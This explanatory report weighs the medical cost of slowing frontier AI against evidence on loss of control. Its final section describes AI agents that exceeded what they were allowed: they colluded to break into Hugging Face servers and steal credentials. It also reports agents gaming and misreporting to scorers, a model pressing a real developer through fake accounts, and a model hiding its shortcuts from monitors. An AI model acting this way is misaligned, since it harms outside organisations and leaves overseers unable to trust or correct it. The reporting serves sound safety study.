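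Four American stroke centres tested software that detects a blocked artery on a brain scan and messages the treatment team. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the software. Delays of minutes can affect recovery from a stroke, but the researchers did not design the trial to show whether patients recovered better.

Another program checks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, it detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of patients without the disease. It could help clinics with no eye doctor, where many patients would otherwise go unexamined.

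### A general model as a second opinion

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also consult GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Expert raters scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

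GPT-4 scored 92% working alone on the same cases. The doctors gained almost nothing from using it, even though it outscored them. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first guess, but the trial did not test either explanation. Sánchez offers another untested explanation, that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it.

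If that is right, a better model might do little for patients until hospitals change how doctors use it or let it decide some cases alone. The trial is weak support for letting it decide, because it used only six written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and written down what mattered. That is a large part of a doctor's work. GPT-4 also dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the models on sale in December 2026, so the trial cannot show how much a current model would help.

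### When AI makes doctors worse

Some experiments deliberately give doctors bad advice. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win their trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

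A program can also mislead people when it overlooks a cancer. Ten British screening readers spotted 71% of such cancers when working alone and 39% with the program's help, apparently because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance. Training may not be enough to prevent this kind of error. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when the researchers planted errors in a language model's suggestions. Every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so it did not test whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

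In these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a working product is. MASAI is a better guide to everyday screening because its radiologists used working software on real patients. The women in its AI group had no more interval cancers than those screened without AI. But MASAI tested one program in one country. A hospital that buys a less accurate program, or uses a good one on patients unlike those in its training data, could see results closer to those in the experiments. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when the researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert instead of an AI.

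Doctors who use AI may also lose skill. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months afterwards. The study covered 1,443 procedures but had no separate comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients might explain the fall. If the loss of skill is real, the centres could still have a higher detection rate than before while they use the software, since the trials found gains of 9 to 14 points. A hospital that later stopped using the software could have a lower detection rate than if it had never adopted it.

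Both kinds of harm can occur with a program that works well most of the time, but some programs used in hospitals do not. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who sees one alert at a time cannot detect these error rates. The study did not measure how many patients suffered as a result, but it shows that a specialised system can be unreliable.

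The evidence of harm comes mainly from small studies, while the evidence of benefit includes large trials. Sánchez points out that this may be because researchers usually plan trials to detect a benefit.

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs until the patient can no longer breathe properly. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring without reversing it. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target for a new treatment, rentosertib, and to design the drug. One program picked out an enzyme called TNIK as a likely cause of the scarring, and another proposed molecules that would block it. The programs, which the company describes as generative AI, generate chemical structures and are specialised for drug discovery. Getting from the target to a drug candidate took roughly 18 months,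 according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the first trial in patients, a Phase 2a study designed mainly to check safety. The researchers, who include Insilico's chief executive, randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had some adverse event, as did 71% of those on the placebo. The side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea.

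The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml among the 17 on placebo. Lung function normally only declines in this disease, so any rise is striking. But the groups were tiny, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 11 to 186 ml for the drug and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the gap between the groups at 119 ml, give or take about 130, so the drug may have had no effect. Insilico reported that the benefit grew with the dose, which counts in the drug's favour, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*. Patients' reports of their quality of life were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase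 2a Trial*.

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which should settle whether rentosertib works. According to Respiratory Therapy, 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main outcome is how fast their lung capacity declines over the year. The Phase 2a researchers had called for longer trials with a larger and more varied group of patients from around the world. This trial is longer and larger, but it is confined to one country.

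If the trial goes well, approval should take three to four years, with more than half of that time spent recruiting patients. According to Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, the company expects to enrol its last patient in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. Insilico identified the drug's target at the end of 2019. Its AI sped up mainly the first year and a half, after which, its chief executive told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even on this schedule, the drug will have taken almost 11 years from then to approval.

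### How drugs found with AI fare at each phase

One drug cannot show whether AI is good at finding drugs, since conventional methods also produce some successes. A fairer test is to count how many AI-discovered drugs pass each phase of testing. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a small number of people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

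Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count in 2024, finding that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished Phase 1 had passed. The newest count comes from IQVIA, which sells data and research services to drug makers. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) compared drugs from small companies that used AI with drugs from similar companies that did not.

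| Phase | AI-discovered drugs, 2024 count | AI-enabled drugs at small companies, 2026 count | Published industry averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 passed | 75% passed | 40% to 70% |
| 2 | About 40% passed | About the same as similar drugs without AI | 29% to 40% |
| 3 | No figure | Too few results | 25% to 58% |

Roland calls the Phase 1 result a substantial advantage over similar companies, though the number of drugs was small and success rates across the whole industry did not change. A 75% success rate is impressive against an industry average of 50% but barely noticeable against the 70% that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives as a rough guide, so Roland's comparison with similar companies is more informative than one with an industry average.

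The same problem affects Phase 2. Several reviews treat the 40% success rate in the older count as ordinary, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, which sells data to investors, considers it better than the current average of 29%. PitchBook also notes that the companies had completed just ten trials. If four of the ten succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, so neither interpretation has much support.

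*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why AI might help in Phase 1 and not in Phase 2. A drug usually passes Phase 1 if the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing such molecules. To pass Phase 2, the drug must also act on something that drives the disease, so even a well-designed molecule will fail if the biologists chose the wrong target. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* give a less flattering explanation for the Phase 1 results, which is that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

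Better results in Phase 1 alone would not transform medicine. Typically, 52% of drugs pass Phase 1, 29% of those pass Phase 2, 58% of those pass Phase 3, and regulators approve 91% of the drugs that remain. About 8 in every 100 drugs that enter trials therefore reach patients. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 75% and leaving the others unchanged would increase that to about 11, which would be a worthwhile gain but would still leave about 89 failing.

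Several drugs found with AI have failed or stalled. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists a Recursion drug that showed limited efficacy and a programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's results suggested the approach did not work well. Such failures are normal in drug development and do not show that AI is worse than older methods.

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of 18 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda. In one trial, 35% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those taking a rival pill, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027.

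People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, which chemists were using long before the current wave of AI. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) names rentosertib as the most advanced AI drug, although zasocitinib has finished Phase 3 and rentosertib has only begun it. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, someone will probably call it the first AI-discovered medicine, but the benefit to patients doesn't depend on whether that description is accurate.

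### What trials can and cannot settle

A trial measures the effect of one product on one group of patients. MASAI gives a Swedish health service good reason to buy Transpara, and nearly all the benefits measured in trials so far come from specialised systems like it. Those benefits are real, but saving radiologists' time is a much smaller achievement than ending cancer. The disappointing result with GPT-4 is also not evidence that a superintelligence couldn't end cancer.

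Trials also take years to produce results. MASAI enrolled its first patients in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Over a similar period, AI companies replaced their general models many times, so published trials will nearly always describe old models. The newest models may be much more useful to doctors, or may make new kinds of mistakes, and nobody can tell which from trials of older models.

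Superintelligence does not exist, so it cannot be tested in trials, and forecasts about it have to rest on other arguments. But clinical trials can test one assumption behind those forecasts. To cure most diseases, an AI system would have to be much better than people at working out what causes them, and that skill should lead to more drugs passing Phase 2. If 70% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 2 across a few hundred trials, that would be strong evidence that AI was solving the hardest part of drug discovery. So far, the success rate is about 40% across ten trials, and a newer count found no difference between AI-discovered drugs and others.

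## Estimates of how much medicine would lose from a slowdown

Even if AI became far better than people at finding the causes of disease, patients would still have to wait while doctors tested the resulting drugs. The medical loss from slowing AI therefore depends on how much of the process from idea to treatment AI can speed up, and on whether this requires frontier models or only specialised systems.

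### A century of medicine in ten years

The best-known optimistic forecast is by Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guesses that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, biology and medicine would make the progress that human researchers would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. Doctors might then prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness, and people might live to 150. He stresses that all of this could easily be wrong.

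Amodei's estimate rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks account for more than half of all progress in biology. They include mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on talent than on money or long experiments. The same few researchers often make several of them, and some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.

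CRISPR is a weaker example than it seems, because it is an obvious missed opportunity only in hindsight. Bacteria have many other curious features that never led to a treatment, and a cleverer researcher might still have had to test many of them to find the useful one.

Amodei accepts that factors other than intelligence can limit progress. In biology, cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where accelerators cannot test all the theories that physicists have proposed. Some systems are so chaotic that even an enormous computer could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Laws and ethics restrict what anyone may do to patients, and the laws of physics also set limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for example by designing experiments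 on cells that replace slower ones on animals. But because of them, he doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year.

His forecast for cancer exceeds what the trend he bases it on would produce in a century. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and suggests that AI could bring a reduction of 95% or more. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years.

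In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". The 2024 forecast counted from the arrival of powerful AI, so the new one assumes that such AI exists already or very soon will. Yet he argues for pacing in the same essay, because an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He knows what such a delay can mean, since his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He has also admitted, in a post quoted by the newsletter Transformer, that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

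### Whether better drugs mean faster trials

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes.

Her main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and these tests predict the effect on people unusually well. About 84% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to wait for enough patients to break bones, which typically takes 10,000 to 16,000 people, three to five years and at least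 $500 million.

Amodei's essay contains a partial answer. He thinks trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The statistics support him. If a trial divides its patients equally between a new drug and the usual treatment, the number of fractures that researchers have to observe is roughly

42/(ln *h*)²

where *h* is the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the usual treatment. (The trial then has a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance.) A drug that prevents a fifth of fractures needs about 840 of them, one that prevents half needs about 90, and one that prevents nine-tenths needs about 8. So a really good drug could prove that it works in a much smaller or shorter trial.

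Researchers would still have to show that a drug with very large effects is safe. To rule out a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, they have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works, and they have to follow patients for three years to find a side effect that takes that long to appear. New drugs also seldom have such large effects where good treatments already exist. Amodei points to the covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, but those trials took place in a pandemic, when volunteers were catching the disease every day. By contrast, people might have to take a drug against ageing for decades before researchers could tell whether it lengthened their lives.

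Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. Whether regulators accept these early measures affects which diseases companies work on. The FDA accepts them in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Teslo cites a study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. But the effort to get bone density accepted took 12 years, partly because the data were scattered among companies that had little reason to pay for work that would also help their competitors.

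Teslo also recommends Australia's system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her that trial sites there start treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States. None of these reforms requires stronger AI, so a government that slowed AI could use them to make up some of the lost time.

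### Shortage of data and shortage of good targets

An AI that reliably picked drugs that will succeed would need a great deal of data from people, and much of that can come only from trials. Transformer contrasts this with AlphaFold, which learned from the Protein Data Bank, a huge and tidy collection of structures that biologists had already measured. Cancer has no such collection. Measuring what is in a cell usually kills it, so nobody can measure a tumour cell and then watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, also thinks that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives are bigger obstacles than a lack of intelligence, according to the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*.

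Investors' figures fit this account. *Uneven Frontiers*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in a decade while US approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. The consultancy Bain & Company reports that trials now take over a third longer than ten years ago. More candidates alone evidently do not produce more medicines, but that could be because many of the extra candidates were poor. *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (Greka, 2026) argues that drug development is slow and often fails because researchers struggle to find the right target.

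If Greka is right, better AI could save much more than the time chemists spend on discovery, because companies often learn that a target was wrong only after years of trials. Abhishaike Mahajan works at Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. In *AI After Drug Development*, he says companies rarely lack interesting ideas but find it enormously expensive to test them. He puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would count a fall to 70% as success. At that rate, 30 of every 100 attempts would succeed instead of 5.

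### What a one-year delay would cost

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four spent on discovery and eight on testing and approval. These figures are realistic, since Applied Clinical Trials' *The Evolving Role of AI in Shifting the Bottleneck* (2024) gives a total of 10 to 12 years, and *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* attributes about a third of the time and cost to the work before human trials. If AI made discovery instant, the process would still take eight years, which is 1.5 times as fast. A process ten times as fast would take about 14 months in total, which is why Amodei's forecast depends on trials that take a year.

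If an AI that can make discoveries instantly arrives in 2029 instead of 2028, the effect on patients depends on what was delaying their drug.

| Situation in 2028 | Drug available if AI arrives in 2028 | Drug available if AI arrives in 2029 | Loss to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to treat the disease, and only the new AI can find out | 2036 | 2037 | One year |
| Human researchers are six months from finding the drug themselves | 2036 | Mid-2036 | Six months |
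| The drug exists, but its maker cannot start trials until 2030 | 2038 | 2038 | None |

Osteoporosis is close to the bottom row, because companies know how to find drugs for it but don't want to pay for the trials. Alzheimer's disease is closer to the top, because researchers still don't understand its causes. Any estimate of what medicine would lose depends on how many diseases belong in each row, and there is no good count of them.

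In the top row, a delay in AI still harms patients when trials are slow, although sceptics sometimes suggest otherwise. Patients lose a full year of the drug's benefits whether testing takes eight months or eight years, but with long trials they lose it in 2036 rather than in 2028, so different patients are affected. With long trials, a patient who will die in 2033 would miss the drug even without the delay, so the delay does not affect her. A campaigner who multiplies each day's deaths by the length of a pause is wrongly including many people like her. Bostrom also expects trials to hold back any early benefit.

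Scientists could also keep using existing models during a slowdown, so the estimate in the top row applies only if the next model could find a drug that the current one cannot. The loss would be even smaller under pacing, unless discovery depends on one particular large gain in ability.

Patients still have to wait for treatments to reach them after approval. Amodei guesses that about half the health benefits of AI might reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, and says even that would take a huge effort. Slow distribution could easily delay treatment for patients there by more than a one-year pause in training would.

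### Powerful tools without full autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI can deliver most of the medical advances people want without superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would forbid systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three, and would allow what he calls "Tool AI", which lacks at least one. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go extremely well but can do nothing else. A system that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action is general and intelligent without being autonomous. An agent that could run a drug company's research for months by itself would have all three properties.

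Governments would enforce this mainly by capping the computing power that developers may use to train and run a model. Few companies make the necessary chips, and they could build some of the limits into the hardware. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm it did, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Makers of more limited tools would have some protection. Tools with some autonomy would also need a guarantee, which Aguirre defines as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

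In his chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that society "may lose surprisingly little". He argues that the world already has millions of talented scientists, and he would rather give them better tools than build a data centre full of digital geniuses. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but says almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until it could build stronger systems safely. That is fair for a five-year wait, in which under 4% of people now alive would die at present rates, but it is not true of a 40-year wait, which about half of them would not survive.

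The proposal is also out of date. In March 2025, Aguirre thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed about as capable as the best systems of the time. The models on sale in December 2026 are much more capable and often work alone for long periods. A cap at the 2025 level would now take away abilities scientists already use, which is harder to justify to patients than forgoing abilities nobody has yet.

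### An AI that explains and does not act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, proposes building AI that is general and intelligent but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, called "Scientist AI", and Bengio has since started a non-profit to develop it. The system's world model proposes theories that might explain the data and estimates how likely each is. Its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer. Developers would train the system only to explain a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing in training by influencing the world. It would keep no memory from one question to the next.

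Suppose doctors want to know why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug. The system might give a 50% chance to the theory that the tumour's cells pump the drug out, and 50% to the theory that the drug's target has mutated. It then looks for the experiment that would reduce this uncertainty most. A measurement that would come out the same under both theories provides no information, one that settles the matter provides one bit, and one that gives the right answer nine times in ten provides about half a bit. People carry out the experiment, add the result to the data and ask the system again.

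Leaving the experiments to people would slow research, though perhaps not by much. If a study on mice takes three months, a scientist who spends an afternoon checking the plan adds very little time. The delays Teslo describes are therefore also a reason to think that medicine would lose little by using AI systems that don't act alone. Software, where each experiment takes a fraction of a second, would lose far more from this kind of supervision.

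The paper sets out a research plan, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that unintended goals could emerge during training and that this threat needs more study. A user could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers back to it with new observations, so the design protects people only if someone controls its use. The team thinks that, for most scientific work, specialised systems might be enough "for now", or could at least assist human researchers.

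### The case that medicine needs general models

Amodei thinks AI could speed up biology by acting as a virtual biologist that invents new methods, plans experiments and tells robots or people how to carry them out. He thinks people who see AI only as a tool for analysing data misunderstand this potential. A virtual biologist might also design better specialised systems, including successors to AlphaFold, in which case a halt to frontier training would eventually slow specialised medical AI as well.

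General models have begun to do original research, most visibly in mathematics. By July 2026, someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, for three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious flaw in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The model took 60 hours to find the flaw, which experts had missed in two years of examining HAWK.

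Nobody designed these models just for algebra or cryptography, so their results are good evidence that general models can produce ideas that specialists missed. They are weaker evidence about medicine, because medical ideas are harder to check. HAWK's designers could see that the attack worked and withdrew their proposal the next day, but a doctor cannot tell whether a new cancer drug works by reading a description of it.

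The other reason to think medicine needs commercial frontier models is that business revenue covers much of the cost of training them. If a limit cut that revenue, few research funders would make up the difference for a model that might be out of date within a year.

This argument is much stronger for general models than for specialised ones, which have their own funding. Transformer reports that more than $70 billion went into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Aguirre expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry, because companies would spend their money improving smaller systems. Companies could also keep selling their existing models if training were halted, although they would have less reason to invest.

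Commercial revenue does not automatically pay for medicine. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer. The world's AI data centres already total about 30 gigawatts, according to Transformer, but they mostly serve customers who use AI for other purposes.

### Which kind of AI produced recent advances

Six results from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what each kind of AI has contributed. Mahajan describes two of them. BindCraft designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, which previously took huge amounts of trial and error by computer. Artera used tissue samples left over from other companies' Phase 3 trials to develop software that predicts which men with prostate cancer will benefit from hormone-blocking drugs.

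| Advance | Kind of AI | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening with Transpara | Specialised | A trial with 105,934 women |
| Early results for rentosertib | Specialised | A trial with 71 patients |
| Artera's prostate cancer test | Specialised | Samples from earlier trials |
| Protein design with BindCraft | Specialised, using AlphaFold | Laboratory experiments |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | General | Direct calculation |
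| Attack on HAWK | General | Mathematical analysis |

All four biomedical advances came from specialised systems, while both results from general models are in fields where people can check an answer without waiting for results in patients. None of the six clearly needed both kinds of AI. A project would need both if, for example, a general model ran BindCraft, read the results and chose the next protein to design.

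Like any list of medical results, this one is biased towards older technology. Rentosertib's target, for example, dates from 2019. Even an excellent drug found by a general model today would not be approved until the end of 2034 if it needed the eight years of testing in the example above. General models may also have helped to write the software behind newer specialised systems, which a list of finished products would not show.

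Some people also credit new AI with advances that came from older methods. When Moderna's cancer vaccine made headlines in 2026, enthusiasts called it a discovery of the new AI. Transformer points out that its developers used a kind of machine learning that biologists had used for years, and that human trials began before ChatGPT was released.

If a government halted frontier training now, patients would therefore probably lose few of the new drugs they can expect before the early 2030s. They could lose many more after that if general models become as good at biology as they already are at mathematics.

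## Experiments and incidents bearing on loss of control

A halt to frontier training could eventually deprive patients of new drugs, so its supporters need good evidence that frontier models are dangerous. No AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control. But AI agents have repeatedly broken their developers' rules, both in laboratory tests and, since January 2026, on the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

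The best-documented case happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is more independent. OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation but could remove confidential details from the report.

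### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, no other route would count. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI wanted to see what its models could do, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than those in the versions its customers use.

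ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible because the specified flaw offers no way into the program. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another.

The discussions began when a stuck agent left a request for help in a shared service for installing software, and others found it. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check.

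About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised they were breaking the rules. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A second paused because its task did not cover harming real systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% soon joined in.

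Some AI agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied showed clear interest in doing this, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, stole passwords and other credentials, and obtained some private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets and one database among what they accessed, and reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software changes released to users. Agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

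Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then many of their runs had ended, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity on its own systems. It began stopping the test runs and linked its agents to the attack the next day. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was.

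OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

METR's account is weakened by its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The three investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they had the model do much of the analysis. They caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

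On the severity scale that Uuk and colleagues cite, the attack counts as serious harm that people could still interrupt. The two companies could revoke the agents' access and stop the programs once they understood what was happening.

### Other incidents with real victims

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A model that attacks a real company because it was told the company is simulated may simply be mistaken, which is weaker evidence of misalignment than an agent writing that its attack is unauthorised. Anthropic later searched 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

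The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

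All these incidents took place during security tests, and the evidence about everyday use is less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users that their agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People are much more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that did its job, so the collection cannot show how common such behaviour is.

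### How often agents cheat in laboratory tests

Researchers can estimate how often agents misbehave by giving many models the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which each model cheats. In one example, an agent assigned to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

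*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between the best models mean little. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. If everyday work offered the same opportunities to cheat, even the best model would do so in about eight of every thousand tasks.

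Rates of cheating were very different in other tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examined 13 models, at least one of which never cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the UK institute's computer-security tests cheated and most would not admit it. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told OpenAI's o3 model to beat a chess program far too strong for it. The model tampered with the game in 88% of runs, according to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026). Because the model could only cheat or lose, that figure is weak evidence of how it would behave on a task it could finish honestly.

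Cheating can also spread from one agent to another, as it did on the message board. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Some of the experiments varied only the label on the cheat, so the study is good evidence that the example itself caused the copying. If a company runs thousands of agents together, catching one cheat may not stop other agents from copying it.

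Google found another reason correction can fail. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

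### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

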